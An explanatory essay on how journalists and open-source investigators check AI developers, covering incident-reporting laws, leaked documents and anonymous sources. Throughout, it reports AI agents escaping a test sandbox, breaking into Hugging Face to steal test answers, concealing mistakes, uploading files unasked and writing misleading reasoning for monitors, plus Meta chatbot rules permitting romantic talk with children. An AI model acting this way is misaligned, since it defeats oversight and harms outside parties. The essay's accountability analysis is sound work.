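# Investigative journalism and open-source intelligence as a check on AI developers

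## What companies must disclose and what outside investigators add

Investigative journalists gather and check evidence themselves to establish facts that a powerful person or organisation has not made public. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is investigation using material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as satellite images, building permits, company filings and archived web pages. "Open source" here does not refer to software. The two practices can overlap, for example when a reporter hears something from a confidential source inside a company and then checks it against public permits. Many OSINT investigators are academics, campaigners or hobbyists rather than journalists. In the 2020s both groups began investigating the companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

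These companies also give access to some contracted evaluators, outside bodies that examine a model or an incident involving one. Such an evaluator may see a model with its safeguards switched off, the model's written reasoning or the company's internal logs. A reporter or OSINT researcher normally sees none of this. A satellite image shows the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof but not which model is training inside. A post that an AI agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a web browser) left on a website shows what the agent wrote but not the instructions it was given. But the investigator needs nobody's permission, and the company does not choose the question, set the time allowed or approve the text.

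The practice grew out of reporting on simpler software. In 2014 Nicholas Diakopoulos, a researcher working with Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, on how journalists could investigate an algorithm whose owner would not explain it. They would feed in chosen inputs, record the outputs and infer the rule connecting them. Diakopoulos discussed search engines' autocomplete suggestions and the prices that online shops showed to different customers. Reporters still test AI products this way, but testing a chatbot cannot reveal what fuel its developer burns for electricity or how the developer obtained its chips. Investigators have had to use other sources to answer those questions.

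### The official channels in December 2026

Governments and the public should learn of a developer's conduct through official channels: the developer's own reports, the evaluators it gives access to, and regulators. Developers began publishing these reports voluntarily. The reports include safety frameworks, in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them, and system cards, which it publishes with a model to describe the model's tests and known problems.

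The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, made both legal duties. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also publish a transparency report, which can take the form of a system card. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful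 human oversight. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details but should describe what kind of material they removed and why.

Other reports go only to the state. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, by default every three months. Both kinds of report are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised and aggregated account of the incidents.

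New York's RAISE Act follows the same design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act's text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definition of an incident but requires developers to report within 72 hours rather than 15 days. It also changes when that period starts, which may matter as much. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by putting off its determination.

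Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets deadlines in days for these reports. Signing the code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show compliance in other ways.

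| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
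| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
| What the public can read | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

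The European regulator learns much more than its American counterparts. An incident report in California or New York only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it arose from internal use. A signatory to the European code must describe the chain of events, the harm and its own response in its first report. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Signatories also give the AI Office their framework and their report on each model, generally without redactions, while the European public gets much less.

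The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The technology news site TNW put the responsible unit's staff at 36.

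### Who decides what counts as an incident

All these reporting duties begin with a judgment by the developer, and a breach in July 2026 showed how important that judgment is. OpenAI was testing how well agents running on two of its models, one unreleased, could hack. The test took place in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause five days later.

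Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident at Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories, though only California's law was in force that July. Three of the categories require actual harm: injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, injury or death after a loss of control, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

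The remaining category, deception, requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, that it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and that the way it did so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena found room for doubt on each condition. The agents did bypass restrictions and try to pass the test with stolen answers, but it was unclear from the public accounts whether they had tried to hide this. The second condition was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the third condition was the hardest to satisfy because the event was so far from mass injury.

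Their objection to the design of these laws seems right. The developer must decide whether an agent was deceptive, or whether an event points to a growing danger, before it has a duty to report, but an incident report would often help to answer those questions. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If it decides that an event falls short of the definition, outsiders usually can't dispute the decision or even learn that it was made.

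European law goes further, setting a separate five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the act, and note that OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. They warn that future incidents may not be reportable. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market, whereas OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach chiefly to an internal research model it had never released. Whether the duties cover such a model was still unsettled in October, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test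 over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubt over whether the act covers models that escape from testing.

Misbehaviour without measurable harm is even harder to fit into the reporting rules. Under the code, a "near miss" is a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Signatories must consider near misses when they review their frameworks and update their model reports, but no deadline obliges them to report one on its own. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had filled a dormant German wiki with posts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, pointed out that this case fitted neither the deadline for security breaches nor the one for serious harm. OpenAI did eventually file a report on it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed this to Reuters but would not say when the report arrived, so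 nobody outside can judge whether OpenAI filed "without undue delay". In another case, the so-called RubyGems incident, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI had sent no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv added that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

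OpenAI has tried to fill part of this gap itself. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure the company announced in September 2026. Any employee may flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish the clearest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12; complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks an incident should be published can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree. The procedure covers a good deal that the statutes miss. The six incidents OpenAI disclosed that day included models that concealed mistakes and models that uploaded files to public websites without asking the user. But the earliest incident dated from October 2025, about eleven months before it was disclosed, and every step of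 the procedure takes place inside the company.

Developers also keep some control over external evaluators. Under the code, signatories should give evaluators adequate access, information and time (at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests), and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. The evaluators must not depend financially on the company, but the company chooses them, and those who need confidential information must agree to protect it. A signatory can also forgo external evaluators if it judges a new model to be no riskier than an earlier one that meets the code's conditions, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The American laws are looser. A large developer must disclose the extent to which third parties took part in assessing a model, and could comply by disclosing that none did.

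### Where outside investigation comes in

Signatories to the European code commit to looking for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and the code lists OSINT among the methods they can use to gather information about risks generally. The European deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a published investigation can start a deadline when the company's own monitoring has missed the incident. Members of the public may also report incidents directly in California and New York, though officials there are required to review reports from developers but not those from the public. In Europe, anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool, and people who work with a provider have a separate channel for reporting violations confidentially.

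Investigators can also test whether developers keep their published commitments. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, or if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, but a reporter with an internal memo or a researcher who compares a system card with the earlier framework may find the discrepancy first.

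The safety reports leave out much of what developers do. Neither American act requires a developer to report the exhaust from a data centre's gas turbines or how it got restricted chips. Providers in Europe must publish a summary of their training material, but not a full list. Environmental and customs rules cover some of this, and investigators often start with the records that regulators and customs officers keep.

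Evidence this varied is hard to compare unless one puts the same questions to every case:

1. What did regulators, evaluators and the public already know? A leaked memo that repeats a published system card adds little, whereas one that contradicts a statement to a regulator may add a great deal.
2. What evidence did the investigators have? A permit application records what a company told an official it would build, and a photograph records what stood on the site on one day.
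3. How did they check it? This includes attribution, which means showing who is responsible for an observed act or object, and the right of reply, the practice of putting findings to their subject before publication and reporting the answer.
4. What followed? A company may correct a document, change a product, pay a fine or do nothing, and a change that comes after a story did not necessarily come because of it. The company may already have planned it, or a regulator may have been asking the same questions in private.

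## Leaked documents and testimony from employees

Outsiders can rarely find evidence of contract terms, internal rules or arguments between staff and executives that they could photograph or look up. These details normally become public because an employee gives a reporter a document or describes what happened.

### How reporters check inside information

A leaked document may be a forgery, or a draft that the company never adopted. Reporters usually try to authenticate it by asking the company, which risks being proved wrong by another leak if it denies a real document. If the company won't answer, reporters can look for a second copy from someone who did not get it from the first source, compare the document's signatures and formatting with those of genuine ones, and check its names and dates against public filings. The file's metadata, which records who created it and when, may help, but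 it is easy to alter. Reporters often describe a document without publishing it, because small differences between copies can reveal who leaked it. Readers then have to trust the reporter's account of its contents.

A reporter using testimony has to find out how the person knows. Someone who attended a meeting is in a better position to know what happened than someone who heard about it later, and two employees who heard the same thing from one colleague count as one source. To corroborate an account, the reporter therefore needs a second person with independent knowledge or a record from the time, such as a message, calendar entry or court filing. Readers can seldom check any of this, since "people familiar with the matter" could describe a participant or a participant's friend.

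The right of reply is partly a matter of fairness, but it also helps reporters check the story. A company that receives specific findings before publication can point out errors, and it sometimes concedes more than the reporter could have proved. A refusal to comment is only weak evidence of whether the findings are true.

A leaked document is usually stronger evidence than an anonymous source's recollection. Its author wrote it before anyone knew outsiders would read it, its wording doesn't change, and the reporter can ask the company about an exact sentence. An anonymous source may misremember or hold a grudge, and faces few consequences for being wrong.

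Documents can also mislead, mostly because of what is missing. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported from internal papers that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods, in a story collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the papers gave "a selective view" and called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, but declined to give it. Stone also disputed that the team vetting suspect advertisers was barred from costing Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue. He said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, but the manager in charge had written at the time, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The manager's sentence seems the better evidence of how staff understood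 the number, though not of whether Meta would have enforced it.

### Contracts and rules in the company's own words

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for life, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many that was probably worth millions of dollars. The secrecy clause helps to explain why the public had known almost nothing about these terms. The agreement also bound some of the people best able to say whether OpenAI was keeping its safety promises.

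OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a post the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Five days after the first story, Piper published a second that checked that claim against company documents, several of which Vox reproduced. In a message that also leaked, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier. But Vox had a separation letter, signed by Kwon, that required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Altman had signed incorporation papers for the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider dated those papers to 10 April 2023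 and quoted Piper's view that several passages gave the company nearly arbitrary power. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after only seven days.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* says the papers suggest that Altman knew about the clause. That goes a little too far, because his signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he read the clause. The papers do show that at least one senior executive handled the document containing it. They can't test Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, because they show only that the company had the power to do so. Even if OpenAI never used that power, the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet.

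OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. If Kwon's account of the timing is right, the company had begun to correct the paperwork before Piper published. Once the letters were out, the public could check most of the rest of his account against them. What Altman knew came up again in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about the extent of his knowledge of and involvement in the company's practices. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he gave his name, and a witness who knowingly makes a false declaration to a court can face penalties that an anonymous source does not.

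On 14 August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters that Meta's written rules for its chatbots allowed some of the behaviour that other outlets had already described. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the bots flirted and engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers, and Fast Company had found that some of Meta's sexually suggestive bots resembled children. A company can answer reports like these by saying that the software malfunctioned or that the testers provoked it, but that explanation is harder to defend when its own rules allow the behaviour.

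Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, defined what the staff and contractors who build and train its chatbots should treat as acceptable. The standards permitted a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and gave examples, but prohibited it from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed false medical information and, on request, a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

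Horwitz had seen the document, and Meta confirmed that it was genuine. Stone said the passages about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters sent its questions earlier in the month. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Several departments had approved the document, which is hard to reconcile with Stone's claim that the passages contradicted company policy, unless those departments had not read it closely. Meta declined to share the revised version, so outsiders could not verify the change.

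The same reporting also drew on testimony and chat transcripts. Two people who had attended meetings or knew of them said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions. Meta did not comment, and readers have no way to check the claim. In a companion story, the family of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke, gave Reuters transcripts of his chats with a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie". The chatbot repeatedly told him that it was a real woman and gave him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet it and died three days later. The transcripts document one conversation, and the standards did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing a meeting. The two pieces of evidence are stronger together, because the chat alone might have been a malfunction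 and the gap in the rules might never have affected a user.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" on how these systems can be expected to behave, which he saw as a reason for companies to publish more of them. Meta's standards do show what the company was prepared to accept. But they expressly did not describe ideal or even preferable answers, and they did not record how often the bots gave the answers that were allowed.

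The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he asked Zuckerberg for every draft and final version of the standards and for records showing who had removed the passages, when and why. Senator Edward Markey, who had written to Meta about its chatbots in 2023, wrote again to say that Meta had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. According to Reuters, Meta made the change slightly earlier, in response to the news agency's questions. This is one of the few cases where a company connected a change to a reporter's inquiry. The change was narrow, though, and Meta kept the provisions that let bots give false information and engage in romantic roleplay with adults.

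### A review that missed what sources knew

Microsoft had investigated itself, with help from an outside firm, before reporters published on the Israeli military's use of its Azure cloud. In May 2025, after protests by some of its employees, the company said it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service, or that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza. However, it said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

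On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and from Israeli military intelligence. The documents concerned the arrangement between Microsoft and the unit. The reporters relied on people from the Israeli side for how the unit used the recordings, including the claim that officers had drawn on them to prepare air strikes. Microsoft replied that it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored and had understood the work to concern cybersecurity.

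Microsoft opened a second review nine days later, overseen by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting elements of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some services for a unit within the ministry. Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

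Microsoft could examine its own records and question its own staff, while the reporters had also spoken to people who worked for the customer. This difference in access explains the failure of the earlier review better than bad faith does, though it does not rule out bad faith. Even the second review relied on Microsoft's business records and did not open the customer's files, so Smith's announcement confirmed the storage and the services but not what officers did with the calls. The Guardian later reported, again from unnamed sources, that Unit 8200 had moved the data elsewhere within days of the story. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did not stop it.

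### Warnings inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders could read the company's account of the breach but could not tell whether anyone inside had foreseen it. On 29 September, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported that two employees had warned senior executives months earlier. Business Standard (2026) reprinted the opening as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. In e-mails the reporters viewed, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

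The reporters did not name the two employees, who were not authorized to speak publicly about sensitive matters. The employees' e-mails are the best evidence in the story. The statement that OpenAI then took no additional precautions rests on the employees' word. It matters at least as much as the e-mails, because a manager can dismiss a warning in writing and still act on it. The exchange also does not show that closer monitoring would have stopped the Hugging Face attack.

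The rest of the Times story drew partly on named outsiders. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a long Chinese account of the story, reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, said the flaw could have given him full access to employees' Slack conversations. In messages the Times saw, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, at first belittled the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, reported a flaw that let an attacker who had already compromised a device read a user's entire ChatGPT history. Wardle said the report sat in OpenAI's official programme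 until he contacted friends at the company and Stuckey directly. OpenAI paid $500, fixed the flaw and acknowledged it in its release notes.

These bug reports are easier to verify than the employees' complaints, because the researchers can answer questions and the release notes are public. They support a related but different claim, since a company can be slow to fix a leak in its chat system and still supervise its model tests well, or the reverse.

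OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns and acted promptly on the flaws that outside researchers found. He also said that OpenAI knew it had to improve faster and had slowed some of its development. His reply, as 凤凰网 relayed it, did not address the e-mails. The employees got stronger support from OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, who acknowledged in an interview with MIT Technology Review that week that the tests had been flawed, though he did not say that anyone had warned him. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026), Chen called the break-outs accidents from one cluster of activity in May and June, under testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. He said the company now monitored all its training runs, not only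 its deployed models.

OpenAI announced two major decisions shortly before the story was published, so its publication did not prompt either one. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models a few days before the story appeared, and the day before publication it said that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' safety concerns. The reporters may have sent their questions before OpenAI made either decision, but no public evidence connects the questions to the decisions.

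Reuters reported in November 2026, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI staff had been warning the company's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. AsiaOne (2026) carried the story as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*. The story was prompted by the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors had charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

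OpenAI's reply considerably narrowed that claim, which alone might have led readers to conclude that any employee could steal a model. The company said that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository did not contain all its code or any model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. One of Reuters' sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said that recent actions showed the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

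A former researcher, Will DePue, made a similar criticism under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Reuters' other sources are anonymous, as are the two employees in the Times. The two stories seem to corroborate each other, but readers cannot tell whether some of the same people spoke to both newsrooms. Employees have reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, a dispute Forlini (2026) describes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

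Sometimes a company confirms the essential facts once a reporter has them. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had debated the previous year whether to alert police about a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence. That user went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI confirmed that it had closed the account in June 2025 and said the conversations had not met its threshold for telling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. This left little dispute about what the company had known, and debate shifted to whether the threshold was right. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would refer such an account under its revised criteria. Review capacity is a separate problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group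 of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

An old memo can be genuine and still contain a disputed opinion. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They had memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work there before he co-founded Anthropic. According to Tech Brew, the first item in one Sutskever memo's opening list of what he considered Altman's habits is "Lying". Amodei wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

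Sutskever and Amodei wrote these documents while the events were fresh, so they can't have invented their distrust afterwards. But Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that both men left to found AI companies. The documents are good evidence of what two senior colleagues believed, but weaker evidence that those beliefs were correct.

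Records could in principle settle some of the New Yorker's other findings. In 2023 OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. The magazine reported that the team received only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. Only OpenAI could publish the logs needed to check this. Altman gave the magazine a vague answer about safety in general, saying that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run safety projects or "safety-adjacent" ones.

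### What anonymous sources can establish

Reporters sometimes publish stories based on unnamed sources, without any document they can show or describe. How much readers should rely on such a story depends partly on how many sources it has, but more on what those sources claim.

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal. Their letter supposedly warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity, and some at the company connected it with a project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems. Reuters said it had been unable to see the letter and that the researchers who wrote it had not responded. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that the company's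 research progress had played no part in Altman's dismissal.

The two accounts cannot both be wholly right, and readers cannot tell which to believe. A copy of the letter with a date and a recipient would settle whether it reached the board, while more anonymous sources on either side would not help much. When the Verge asked Altman about Q* soon afterwards, he referred to an "unfortunate leak", which suggests that the project was real. His remark is little evidence about the letter, and none about whether the board acted on it. Many readers nevertheless took the report as an explanation for his dismissal, although that was the part with the least support.

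Axios's report of 26 September 2026 had a different weakness, which was that its headline suggests more break-ins than its evidence supports. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps "outside evaluators would consider problematic". Mills's unnamed sources said that the cases ranged from bypassed guardrails to escapes from sandboxes. The count included failed attempts, and some cases came from tests in which the companies were deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known harm in the real world.

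Mills gave readers some information for checking the total in her headline. Her sources said that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour would produce a large total. She also pointed to the public system card for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which gives a rate of 1.5% for attempts to escape a sandbox in an adversarial test where the model could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a company would need about 1.3 million runs to record 20,000 attempts. The total is therefore plausible if the companies count several kinds of misbehaviour over a very large number of runs, but readers cannot confirm it. Outsiders do not know who did the counting, how the cases divide between the two companies, or what a model had to do for its behaviour to count as an incident.

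OpenAI did not confirm or dispute the number in its published reply. Its spokesperson discussed the pause in training, while Altman acknowledged on X that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". A few days later, the Times counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations or tried to. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things, so the difference between them does not in itself show a cover-up.

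On 24 November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said many employees at both companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

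More than two dozen sources are good evidence that such a debate was going on. Their accounts don't establish how many employees "many" refers to, because worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, and Mills gave neither a survey nor a total. The story also contains factual claims about the models, most importantly that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. These claims could be widely believed and still be false, so they need separate evidence, such as test results or transcripts, which the companies hold.

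The public record supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the companies had stronger models than those they sold. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making models behave as intended) had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. In these replies, neither company disputed that employees were worried or said what the models had done in the tests.

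## Public records, court exhibits and broken promises

Investigators without a source inside a company can still compare what it promised with what it did. They collect its dated statements, including policies, testimony, tax filings and letters to officials, and put them in chronological order. They compare each version of a policy with the previous one, often using a web archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Then they look for anything the company did that broke a promise still in force at the time.

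Software can do some of the work of comparing policy versions. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms and policies, saves each version with the time and a 64-character code computed from the file. Changing even one letter of the file almost certainly changes the code. In September 2026, ConductAtlas logged a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published to comply with California's SB 53, and concluded that only the formatting was different. Software flags formatting changes as readily as deleted promises, so a person still has to read both versions.

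A company that weakens a promise before acting has not broken it, so the dates matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Weakening or abandoning a promise may be worse for the public than breaking it once, but it is a different accusation and requires different evidence.

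### The OpenAI Files

The best-known collection of this kind is *The OpenAI Files*, a website that two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published on 18 June 2025. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, had been gathering public information about OpenAI for about a year. The collection is more than 50 pages long, according to the Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works*.

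The compilers sorted their concerns into four areas: OpenAI's restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. OpenAI once limited investors' profits to at most 100 times their investment, so that if AI came to do all human work, the proceeds beyond that would go to humanity. In the simplest example of their method, the compilers set this promise beside the company's plan to remove the limit. OpenAI had already given up part of its restructuring plan by then. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* notes that in May 2025, after a backlash, the company recommitted itself to nonprofit governance.

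The Tech Oversight Project's press release *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) cites more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Little of the material seems to have been new. The findings on exit agreements and threats to employees' equity covered what Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox a year earlier. The compilation's contribution was to put scattered reports in one place, where readers could see a promise next to its reversal and check both.

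They were also campaigners who wanted to stop the restructuring or change its terms, and they chose the material accordingly. In the press release, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the research showed Sam Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". A compilation can show that several people made that accusation, but it doesn't make their accounts more reliable.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware later let OpenAI restructure in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, says the most important is that the new corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. It is hard to tell whether the Files influenced those terms, but the terms gave later investigators a list of commitments that OpenAI had made to officials who could enforce them.

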